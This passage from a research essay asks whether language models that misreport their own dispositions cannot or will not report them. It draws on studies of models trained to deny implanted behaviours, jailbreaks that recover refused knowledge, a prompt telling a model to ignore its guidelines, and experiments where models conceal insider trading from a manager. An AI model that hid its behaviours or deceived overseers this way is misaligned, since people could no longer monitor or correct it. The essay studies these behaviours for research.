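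An output block is suppression, which is consistent with Premise 4. A broken route or erasure is degradation, and either would make the premise false. A false description is suppression if it only outweighs the preference, but degradation if it has replaced the connection that made accurate reports possible.

It is hard to predict whether training a model to deny a preference will only block the report or also damage the model's access to the preference. If every training example rewards "no", the simplest solution may be a constant push towards "no", which a single vector could supply. But if the preference pulls the answer towards "yes", training can also reduce the error by weakening that pull, which would damage the route from the preference to the answer. The damage might be slight, because once the constant push has made "no" nearly certain, little error remains to drive further changes.

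### How to tell them apart

Each effect predicts a different combination of results for a gambler that could report its preference before the training.

| Effect | Probe for the preference | Removing the reluctance | Brief retraining on honest reports | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output block | Succeeds | Accurate reports return | Works quickly | Accurate answers |
| False description | Succeeds, and another probe may find "cautious" | Little change until the description weakens | Works quickly if it weakens the description | Answers that fit a cautious model |
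| Broken route | Succeeds | Guesses | Works slowly | Mostly guesses |
| Erasure | Fails for the representation that the reports used | Guesses | Works slowly or not at all | Guesses |

To tell whether denial training damaged access, developers need to compare confession rates between models that gamble and models that don't. Suppose they take 100 gamblers and 100 copies that never learned to gamble, give all 200 the same denial training, and then remove the reluctance. If the training only added a block and the gamblers' original sensitivity (d′) was about 2, roughly 84 gamblers and 16 of the other copies would say yes. If the training nearly destroyed access, the figures might be 55 and 45. The total is 100 in both cases, but d′ is 1.99 in the first and 0.25 in the second.

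Retraining also needs a comparison, because enough honest examples might give access to a gambler that never had it. The examples should concern other dispositions, since a model could learn to say "I am risk-seeking" without any access to its preference. Developers could then calculate how much of the access survived:

$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{denial}}}{n_{\text{never}}},$$

where $n_{\text{denial}}$ is the number of examples the denial-trained gambler needs before it reports accurately, and $n_{\text{never}}$ is the number needed by a gambler that never had access. If these are 30 and 600, $S$ is 0.95, and most of the access probably survived. If they are 570 and 600, $S$ is 0.05. The measure is conservative, because some of the examples only undo the habit of saying no.

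Answering an indirect question requires the same information, but the question doesn't resemble those the risk-seeking model learned to answer with "no". Developers might ask the model how many of its next 20 choices will be risky, or what kind of colleague would balance its weaknesses. Offering it another gamble wouldn't test its access to that information, because it can take the gamble without representing anything about its own preference.

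The predictions partly overlap. A block could spread to indirect questions, and a broken route could leave some of them unaffected if the model had lost only the connection to words like "risk-seeking". A probe could also find some other trace of the fine-tuning. Developers would therefore need all four tests and the control copy that received the same amount of unrelated training.

### Models trained not to confess

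The AuditBench models are the closest real equivalent of a gambler trained to deny its preference. Sheshadri and colleagues found that after the denial training, the models confessed far less often, but all of them still showed their implanted behaviours more strongly than the original Llama. Penalising confessions may have worked so well because it blocked reporting more strongly, or because it did more damage to the models' access to those behaviours.

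The adapter built by Shenoy and colleagues resembles brief retraining on honest reports about other dispositions. It occasionally succeeds with most of the models, so denial training probably didn't erase their access completely, though it could still have damaged it. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, adapters trained on seven categories of behaviour correctly described new behaviours from those categories 64.4% of the time, but their performance on AuditBench levelled off at around 10%. Damage from denial training could explain this gap, but the AuditBench behaviours also differ from the adapters' training examples in content and in how developers instilled them.

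The evidence that training can block a model from reporting what it knows is clearer for knowledge about the world. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes can often predict the answers a jailbreak draws out, even from activations recorded while the model processes unrelated text. Since a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, the model's ability to give those answers must have survived its safety training. But the probes did not always succeed, and stating a fact about the world may depend on different connections from those a model uses to report a fact about itself.

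None of these experiments isolates degradation, which would require comparing the model with control copies after the reluctance is gone. A useful method comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from models. Researchers can measure how quickly a model relearns what it seemed to have lost.

### An activation reader with a blind spot

The best example of damaged access comes from activation oracles, which are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether training an oracle on activations from a model that keeps a secret makes the oracle better at finding that secret.

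They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a word game in which the model gives clues to a hidden word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Then they trained separate oracles on activations from the original model and from the game-playing copies. All the oracles learned from the same questions and differed only in which model supplied the activations. The clearest results come from copies that had trained only on the game and were willing to give clues:

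| Source of the oracle's training activations | Oracle names the hidden word | Oracle names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different hidden word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same hidden word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the loss is general, since training on any game-playing copy made the oracles worse. But the further drop from 71% to 35% is specific to the word in the oracle's own training. Every oracle was less accurate at reading copies trained to refuse all requests for the word, and the differences were smaller for those copies.

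A linear probe still identified the hidden word inside the affected oracles far more often than the 20% expected by chance. The logit lens showed the word becoming less available from the middle layers on. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the changes that oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23, the word became more probable again. The oracles were often confident in a wrong answer, so they weren't simply uncertain.

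The probe may have detected some other trace of each game-playing copy rather than the word itself. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this doubt about their probes on the copies' own activations. In a further test that avoids this problem, they trained copies with two hidden words, "leaf" and "moon", and gave their activations to both kinds of oracle. The oracle trained on a "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Both oracles had the same information, so the difference must come from their training.

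A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in almost all of the oracle's training activations but rarely helped with the training questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Something similar could happen to the gambler during denial training. Its preference is always present and the rewarded answer is always "no", so training does not encourage it to use the preference when describing itself.

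The results show that fine-tuning can selectively weaken the connection between a decodable concept and the word for it. They don't directly test Premise 4, because the oracles were reading other models and nobody rewarded them for denying anything. Removing part of the training also doesn't show that the trained oracle could have reported the word, just as returning to an old copy of the gambler would prove little about the current one.

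### Preference training can also build access

Post-training often teaches models to deny things about themselves, but it can also make self-reports more accurate. Macar and colleagues repeated the injection experiment on published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The model's developers pretrained it, then trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, and finally reinforcement learning.

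DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). It minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The model reduces $L$ by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Imitation only makes the preferred answer more likely.

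The base model often claimed to detect an injection when there was none, and its answers did not reliably distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. To compare the later stages, Macar and colleagues subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate. They also trained the supervised checkpoint further in several ways, using 5,000 preference pairs.

| Model or further training | TPR − FPR, in percentage points |
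|---|---|
| Published supervised checkpoint | −11.5 |
| Published DPO checkpoint | +9.8 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO | +14.4 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then imitation of the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO with shuffled pairs | +0.6 |
| Supervised checkpoint, then DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |
| Base model, then DPO | +8.4 |

Accurate detection therefore appeared with preference training and not with imitation. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter most, since DPO still worked without the reference probabilities. The training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. Accuracy was still modest. The published DPO checkpoint almost never raised a false alarm, so a difference of 9.8 points means it missed about nine in ten injections.

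The supervised model said yes less often after an injection than without one, perhaps partly because injections disrupted its answers. Its negative scores are not evidence that it had intact access and was hiding it. Reversing the preferences lowered the score further, which shows that preference training can harm self-reports as well as improve them. But the reversed training rewarded worse answers in general and did not specifically target denial.

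In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how OLMo 2 1B, a smaller relative of this model that went through the same kinds of training, came to deny being conscious. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for the model's pretraining data, and about 2,664 times per billion in its supervised fine-tuning data. When Šekrst asked the model directly whether it had various kinds of inner life, it claimed to have them 30.0% of the time as a base model, 25.2% after supervised fine-tuning, and 12.4% after DPO.

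Preference training reduced one OLMo model's claims to have an inner life and made another's reports of injections more accurate. The two models differ greatly in size, and nobody measured both effects in the same model. If the effects do occur together, a model could become more inclined to deny one kind of state while gaining access to another. Some readiness to deny may even help, since Gemma can't report injections accurately without its default "no".

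### Effects beyond the self-report

Premise 4 would be safer if training a self-report changed only that report. *Steering Awareness* (2025) gives some evidence that it changes more. Seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were trained to detect vectors added to their activations. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts absent from its training, with no false alarms.

The trained models also complied with 22 percentage points more of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test. They became easier to steer away from correct answers to factual questions, even though they had learned to notice steering vectors. Since removing the refusal signal helped Gemma detect injections, refusal and detection may interfere with each other. But fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the extra compliance might have little to do with what the models learned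 to report. The experiment shows side effects of training models to report steering vectors, but it does not show that training a model to deny something reduces its access to it.

Training a model on falsehoods doesn't necessarily make it dishonest in general. Researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B argue about whether a blog post's author was male or female, then trained it on arguments that reached either the right or the wrong answer. Training on wrong answers had almost the same effects on unrelated tests of honesty as training on right ones. Even when the researchers chose persuasive arguments for a wrong answer, in cases where a probe could usually recover the right one, dishonesty spread only weakly. This counts against the idea that such training creates a broad habit of lying, but a model could still lose access to one disposition without becoming dishonest about anything else.

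It is also unclear whether trained restraint about feelings has wider effects. Plisiecki and colleagues say that little is known about whether models' answers to such questionnaires carry over to what they generate elsewhere. They found that the restraint is triggered by first-person claims of felt experience, not by every mention of the subject. This narrowness suggests a block more than general damage, but a narrow loss of access would produce the same behavior.

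### Denials of experience

The most disputed case is a model's denial that it has subjective experience, or phenomenal consciousness. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if there was any. Six models described an experience in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh in 66%. When the researchers asked the question without that instruction, Claude 4 Opus always described an experience and the other six models never did.

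The researchers then used Llama 3.3 70B to test whether the claims were a kind of role-play. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate features, had identified features related to deception and role-play. They damped or amplified several of these at once and asked the model whether it was conscious. The answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features damped and 16% with them amplified. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, was also higher with the features damped (0.44, against 0.20 with them amplified).

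Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should have made the claims more common. They suggest that the denials may be role-play instead. They also warn that training models to suppress such reports could teach them that recognising their own states is an error, and so make them harder to monitor. That would be close to damaging their access to those states, but the experiments change features in an already trained model and don't test how denial training affected its access.

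The TruthfulQA comparison is between two altered versions of the model, one with the features damped and one with them amplified, so the result could mean that damping made the model more honest, or that amplification made it worse while damping changed little. Damping produced no claims of experience under the control prompts, which lacked the instruction to focus on focusing. Berg and colleagues take this as evidence that damping doesn't simply weaken trained denials. On their view, the instruction might produce the state that the model then reports. But the instruction might also just prompt the kind of text in which people describe their inner lives.

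Berg and colleagues accept that a model could reproduce human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play. In that case, the deception features would not show whether the model's claims of experience are true. Šekrst thinks this is what happens.

OLMo 2 1B denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers, but when Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Removing the formatting that marks an assistant's turn raised its rate of claiming an inner life from 8.0% to 32.4%, close to the base model's rate. The trained denial behaved much like a removable block, but there is no sign that removing it uncovered an accurate report. When Šekrst asked the model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases.

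Šekrst argues that a self-report counts as evidence only if it is about the system that produces it and the state it describes helps to cause it. The second requirement is the same as grounding. Developers trained the denials without checking any inner state, so the denials are no better as evidence than trained claims of experience. Šekrst acknowledges that inner states may still play a part in the denials. The models in these experiments are also far smaller than the assistants most people use.

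In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) studied denial more broadly using DenialBench, a benchmark of 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each model said what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment, responded to that prompt, and then answered questions about the quality of its thinking during the task. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in the later questions in 18.0%. Later denials were much more common in conversations that began with a denial (52–63%) than in those that did not (10–16%).

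DeTure considers the denials shallow because models that gave them often chose prompts about thresholds, erased memories and imaginary archives, which DeTure reads as consciousness under other names. This argument is weak, partly because archives and thresholds are also common subjects in imaginative writing. Prompts explicitly about consciousness were less common after conversations that began with a denial (30.8%) than after other conversations (53.2%), and DeTure takes that as a sign that training suppresses the vocabulary. If both choosing the theme and avoiding it count as evidence of hidden interest, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

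DeTure also argues that a model trained to misrepresent its own states can't be trusted to report accurately on anything else. DenialBench doesn't test whether the damage spreads this way. DeTure proposes the right kind of experiment, which is to train models to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and measure the effect on unrelated self-reports.

### Why a case without a known answer cannot decide

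DenialBench measures whether a model's statements fit together, and DeTure is clear that it has no independent way to establish whether any model is conscious. The same gap prevents any of these experiments from testing Premise 4. Suppose a model has the state in question in a share $q$ of trials, and let $H$ and $F$ be its hit rate and false alarm rate. Its overall rate of saying yes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = qH + (1-q)F.$$

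The 96% that Berg and colleagues found could mean that the model was always conscious and nearly always reported it ($q = 1$, $H = 0.96$), or that it was never conscious and nearly always falsely reported that it was ($q = 0$, $F = 0.96$). If $H$ and $F$ are both 0.96, the model's answers carry no information about whether it was conscious, whatever the value of $q$.

Training a model to deny something could lower $P(\text{yes})$ by raising its criterion for saying yes or by damaging its access to what it denies. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. Developers can create such cases for the gambler, but nobody knows how to make one copy of a model that is conscious and another that isn't.

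A denial of preferences is easier to check, at least if "preference" means a stable pattern of choices. Researchers could ask a model to choose between many pairs of writing prompts and describe the pattern in its choices, then train it to say that it has no preferences and repeat the test. Premise 4 would be false for that model if the pattern survived but the model still described it worse than a control copy did, even after the researchers removed its reluctance to describe it.

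## Which cases the two-way classification gets wrong, and how far it can be defended

A defender of the two-way classification could give up all four premises and rely only on whether the model would report the disposition accurately if nothing discouraged it. If it would, the false report is due to motive; otherwise, the model lacks access. This counterfactual test allows access to vary with the context, and a probe's success counts as access only if the model would also report what the probe finds. The classification still looks exhaustive, because the model either would report accurately or wouldn't.

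The test works well in clear cases. A gambler that has only learned to lie about its preference counts as unwilling, because it would describe the preference correctly if it were not reluctant. The test also classifies the early copy of OLMo 3 better than Premise 3 did. It counts that copy as unable, because the copy could only guess which sentence researchers had altered, even though a probe could find the sentence.

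However, "unable" now covers every failure that isn't due to discouragement. Nothing seems to have discouraged the small Qwen3 models whose reported preferences were the opposite of their choices, so by this test they lack access. But their training did affect their reports, so they are very different from a model that guesses.

### Masks and finks

The counterfactual test treats access as a disposition, something that would show itself under the right conditions. Philosophers have long tried to define dispositions this way. On the simplest definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. A fragile glass, for example, would break if someone struck it.

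Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird showed a problem with this definition. A glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but it seems just as fragile as before. The packing is a mask, which is something that blocks a disposition's effect without removing the disposition. Suppression looks like a mask, and removing Gemma3-27B's refusal signal looks like unwrapping the glass. The counterfactual test handles masks well because its result depends on what would happen without them.

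C. B. Martin described a harder case. A live wire conducts electricity when a conductor touches it, but an attached device can make the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Philosophers call this device a reverse-cycle fink. Unlike packing, it removes the disposition just when it would have shown itself.

A model could have access that disappears in the same way. Suppose the gambler's preference can normally influence what it says, but any question about itself changes its processing in a way that cuts the connection. David Lewis would call Martin's wire live, because it has an internal property that would make it conduct if it kept it for long enough. By the same reasoning, the gambler has access. But access is a capacity to report, and a capacity that disappears whenever someone asks for a report is of little use. Whether the gambler counts as having access depends on whether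 we imagine the connection staying in place, and the counterfactual test doesn't settle whether we should.

Packing is also separate from the glass it protects, whereas a model's reluctance is in the same weights as its access. Sungho Choi argues that a glass isn't fragile if it has an internal property that would remove its fragile structure whenever something struck it. Randolph Clarke and others reject this view. If Choi is right, and the same reasoning applies to reluctance, a gambling model whose own weights always cut the connection has no hidden ability to report.

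The counterfactual test can also indicate access that the model never had. Martin's original fink makes a dead wire live just before a conductor touches it, and an introspection adapter might likewise create the access it seems to reveal. In another of Lewis's examples, someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever anything strikes it, so the dish would break if struck even though it isn't fragile. A gambling model might similarly call itself risk-seeking only because developers have made it say yes to everything. Comparing it with untouched copies would reveal that it says yes indiscriminately, but the same comparison would not detect access that an adapter had created.

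### Two senses of "can"

"Can the model report its preference?" is ambiguous even when we know how the model works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racket or ball has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. A reluctant gambler could likewise have the general ability to report its preference but lack the specific ability while its reluctance is active. "Cannot report" and "will not report" could then both be true of the same answer.

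General abilities also differ in range. Simon Kittle calls an ability global if a person can use it in many circumstances and local if they can use it in only a few. For example, someone may be able to serve only when there is no wind. Qwen 32B's ability to detect injections is fairly local, since it depended heavily on the prompt. Whether we say the model can detect them depends on how many prompts we expect it to succeed with.

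Keith Lehrer imagined a man so averse to red sweets, perhaps because they remind him of blood, that he can't choose to take one. He would succeed if he chose to, but he still seems unable to take one. A gambler whose reluctance is active in every conversation is in a similar position, because nothing suggests that it could decide to set its reluctance aside. Clarke similarly argues that if a mask would stop me from acting, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I can't act.

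Under the counterfactual test, this gambler would still count as unwilling. That classification is useful for developers, who can try to remove the reluctance even if the model can't. But it doesn't mean the model is choosing to hide anything.

### Different ways of removing the discouragement

The counterfactual test gives a single answer only if every reasonable way of removing the discouragement has the same result, and in practice the results differ. Having AuditBench models continue ordinary text helped an AI investigator find their hidden behaviours, but steering them towards honesty did not. A trained vector greatly improved Gemma's detection of injections but made it worse at recognising answers it hadn't written.

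Philosophers often evaluate a claim about what would happen by imagining the smallest change that makes the "if" part true. For a packed glass, that change is removing the packing, but for a model it isn't clear which change is smallest. A new prompt and a steering vector both leave the weights alone, but the prompt may give the model information it lacked, and the vector shifts the activations at every token where researchers apply it. A rank-1 adapter may change only a few thousand numbers, but the change affects every conversation.

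David Manley and Ryan Wasserman avoid relying on a single imagined case. On their account, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of all the specific cases in which C occurs. To adapt this to the gambler, suppose developers have $n$ reasonable ways of removing its reluctance. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the gambler reports accurately after method $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_i$ be the weight they give that method. A measure of access is then

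$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1.$$

If the gambler reports accurately after three of five equally weighted methods, $A$ is 0.6. This measure allows one model to have more access than another, but it makes access a matter of degree. To return to two categories, developers would have to choose a cut-off and justify the weights. Manley and Wasserman's own account has a similar difficulty, since it is hard to say how to count and weigh all the possible ways of striking a glass.

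The test becomes impossible to fail if a defender attributes every inaccurate report the gambler still makes to discouragement that the method left in place. "If nothing prevented the model from reporting accurately, it would report accurately" is true of every model, even one with random weights. Critics have made the same complaint about defining a fragile glass as one that would break if struck unless something interfered. To avoid this, developers need to decide in advance which changes remove reluctance and which supply an ability the model didn't have.

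But a model may have stable access even when its results differ. *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (Gebharter, 2021) argues that the same disposition can support different claims about what would happen, depending on its causal surroundings. The gambler might have a single mechanism for reporting its preference that works with one prompt and fails with another. If so, describing how that mechanism responds to each change would be more useful than asking whether the gambler has access.

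### Can the question lack a yes-or-no answer?

Even if we knew everything about how a model behaves, the question of whether it knows something about itself might have no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, argues that the same can be true of people's beliefs. On his account, believing something means matching, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions we associate with the belief. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to say so, go to the fridge when he wants a beer, and feel surprised if there is none. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief.

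Some failures to show these dispositions don't count against the belief. If Joe is stingy and tells a thirsty guest that he has no beer, he still believes he has some. Schwitzgebel calls such failures excused, and argues that no firm rule separates them from failures that do count. This is a problem for the counterfactual test, which needs much the same rule to decide what counts as discouragement.

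His example of someone between believing and not believing is Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend. When he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, she is suspicious and sees through his excuses. She would admit it to her therapist in some moods and take it back in others. We could know all this and more about her and still have no good reason to say simply that she believes it or that she doesn't. She is sure of opposite things at different times, so calling her 60% confident would also be wrong.

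The gambler could be like Geraldine. Suppose it says it isn't risk-seeking but correctly predicts that it will take 18 of the next 20 gambles. Suppose it also recommends being paired with a cautious colleague to balance its weaknesses, but says it would play safe in a game it has never seen. Some of these answers fit a model that knows its preference and others don't. If Schwitzgebel's account applies, then once we have described all the gambler's dispositions, there is no further fact about what it really knows.

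In *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, Tumulty (2011) applies this idea to a case even closer to the gambler's. She argues that whether someone believes something can also be indeterminate when there is no clear distinction between an inhibited disposition and an absent one. The two-way classification relies on that distinction to separate a model that won't report from one that can't.

We don't know how far an account of human belief applies to models. Dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as Joe's surprise, are central to Schwitzgebel's account, and we can't assume that a model has any such dispositions. Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, argues that Schwitzgebel hasn't shown that in-between states exist, or that degrees of belief couldn't account for them. For example, Geraldine's degree of belief might change with her situation. Schwitzgebel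 would then ask what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son.

Some evidence also suggests that capable models have more coherent beliefs than Geraldine, at least about the outside world. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models medical records, transcripts of a game with hidden roles, and descriptions of social science experiments. They used 500 cases in each area and asked 16 questions about each case, all of which depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease. The models had to give a probability for some questions and make a decision or a bet for others.

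They then tested whether a single number $z$, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could connect all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{yes}_j) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z),$$

where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The constant $\alpha_j$ captures how readily the model says yes to that question, and $\beta_j$ captures how strongly its answer depends on the belief. They inferred $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

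A simple statement about what a model believes can therefore be very useful, even if some cases are indeterminate. But these beliefs were about patients, players and experiments, and a model with coherent beliefs about the outside world may not have coherent beliefs about itself. Researchers could use the same method on many gamblers with preferences of different strengths, asking each one about its preference directly, indirectly and through questions about its future choices. It would be reasonable to speak of how much a gambler knows about its preference if one number predicted the answers well, but not if the answers conflicted as Geraldine's do.

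### Vague borders and separate quantities

A defender can accept all these unclear cases and reply that a distinction can be real even if its border is vague. Noon differs from midnight, although nobody can name the moment when day becomes night. This reply is right about the extremes, since a gambler that describes its preference perfectly once its reluctance is gone differs from one whose preference never influences its self-reports.

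But the reply only helps with cases that fall between the two categories, and some false reports belong to both. If denial training both weakened the gambler's access and made it reluctant to report, its "no" would have two causes, as some of Gemma's denials probably did.

A better defence is to treat access and willingness as two quantities instead of sorting models into two categories. Signal detection theory already does this for yes-or-no reports, using sensitivity (d′) for access and the criterion (c) for willingness. A model can have any combination of the two. "Cannot report" then describes a model with no sensitivity, and "will not report" describes one with high sensitivity and a very high criterion. This version can describe most of the cases that the original classification gets wrong.

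It fails as a guide to action when changing one quantity changes the other. Suppose a group of gamblers has $d' = 2$ and $c = 1.5$. They admit their preference 31% of the time, and untouched copies falsely claim it about 0.6% of the time. If developers could lower the criterion to zero without affecting sensitivity, these rates would become

$$\Phi(1 - 0) = 84\%, \qquad \Phi(-1 - 0) = 16\%.$$

If the same change reduced d′ to 1, the hit and false-alarm rates would become 69% and 31%. The models would be more willing to report the preference but worse at detecting whether they had it. The developers couldn't have predicted this by measuring d′ and c beforehand.

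This could happen with Gemma, which needs its default "no" to report injections accurately. The two quantities are still useful for describing a model before and after a change, but developers have to test whether they can change one without changing the other.

### What a charge of motive needs

A model with a high criterion rarely says yes, but that doesn't show it is trying to mislead anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and says it will not admit doing so. The result looks deceptive, though nothing in the system favours misleading anyone.

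Language models also choose their words partly at random. In one experiment, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log, and sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher probability. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, it will say no in about three conversations out of ten. Researchers should therefore look at the probabilities, or at least ask many times, before they conclude that the model favours the false answer.

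A later correct answer doesn't prove what the model held earlier. Shkolnikov showed the same two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so each model's internal state was also the same. Yet when he later asked which option the model had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten, so it could not have been remembering a different choice each time. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the model assigned that option about 99.9% of the answer probability, which shows that it could retain and report a choice that actually existed.

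The gambler's preference is different because it exists in the weights before anyone asks about it. But suppose the gambler first denies the preference, then reports it when someone explains introspection and asks again. The explanation and the new question have changed the model's internal state, and may have given it access it lacked the first time. Retraining the model between the two answers makes this problem worse, because it also changes the weights. To show that the gambler was hiding its preference, developers would need evidence from the original answer, such as an intervention showing that information about the preference was available for report at the time.

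Researchers also need to show that the model favours a false answer because it misleads someone. In another experiment, the models played a trader who had used inside information and had to answer a manager's question about it. They favoured concealment more when the manager didn't already know, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though concealment brought no financial gain. The effect was much larger for positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than for negatively framed ones (8 points and 1 point).

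An obvious motive can still be the wrong explanation. In an exploratory comparison, telling the models that their objective was to maximise returns made them somewhat more likely to conceal the information, even when concealing it would lose the gains. Shkolnikov also says that evidence of a deceptive strategy doesn't show where the strategy came from. Telling the models to conceal their source raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only an objective and a reason for concealment. He tested only two open models, and in some conditions they did poorly on checks of whether they understood the payoffs.

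A useful test would be to tell the gambler that the person asking has already seen its choices. If it then denies its preference less often than when the person knows nothing, the chance to mislead may be influencing its answer. Researchers would need to try several wordings and check that the gambler wasn't simply picking up the answer from the extra information. If it denies the preference just as often, and untouched copies with the same training also say no, the denial looks more like a habit. The two-way classification labels both cases "will not report", although developers would have much more reason to worry about a model that adjusts its denials to what people know.

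### Six intermediate cases

A single false report can involve several of the cases below. For example, a model might have coarse access that varies with the prompt and also be reluctant to report. The tests for access therefore need control copies as well as the model that gave the false report.

| Case | Two-way verdict | Why it misleads | Identifying test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coarse access**, such as GPT-4o's reported weights (r = 0.54) | Either one, depending on the cut-off | Weak evidence causes errors even in a willing model | Compare reports with behaviour across preferences of different strengths | Train on accurate reports about other dispositions |
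| **Prompt-dependent access**, such as Qwen 32B's detection of injections | "Cannot" if one prompt fails, "will not" if another succeeds | The prompt may change access as well as willingness | Measure d′ under many prompts | Use prompts that work on known cases, and check them on controls |
| **Decodable but unused information**, such as the altered sentence in early OLMo 3 | "Will not", because a probe finds the information | The answer doesn't draw on the information | Change the information inside the model and see whether the report changes | Train a connection between the information and the report |
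| **Suppressed access**, probably part of Gemma's missed injections | "Will not" | Roughly right, but a habit of denial need not be an attempt to mislead | Remove the reluctance in several ways and compare d′ | Reduce the excess reluctance and keep any default "no" that accurate reports need |
| **Degraded access**, a possible effect of AuditBench's denial training | "Cannot", if reports stay inaccurate without the reluctance | The denial training caused the inability | Compare with a copy given unrelated training, including how fast each learns to report | Change the denial training and rebuild access |
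| **Learned false self-description**, such as a gambler taught that it is cautious | "Will not" if the preference can still shape the report, otherwise "cannot" | The model may be repeating what it learned about itself, with nothing to hide | Weaken the description and see whether accurate reports return | Correct the description, then test access again |
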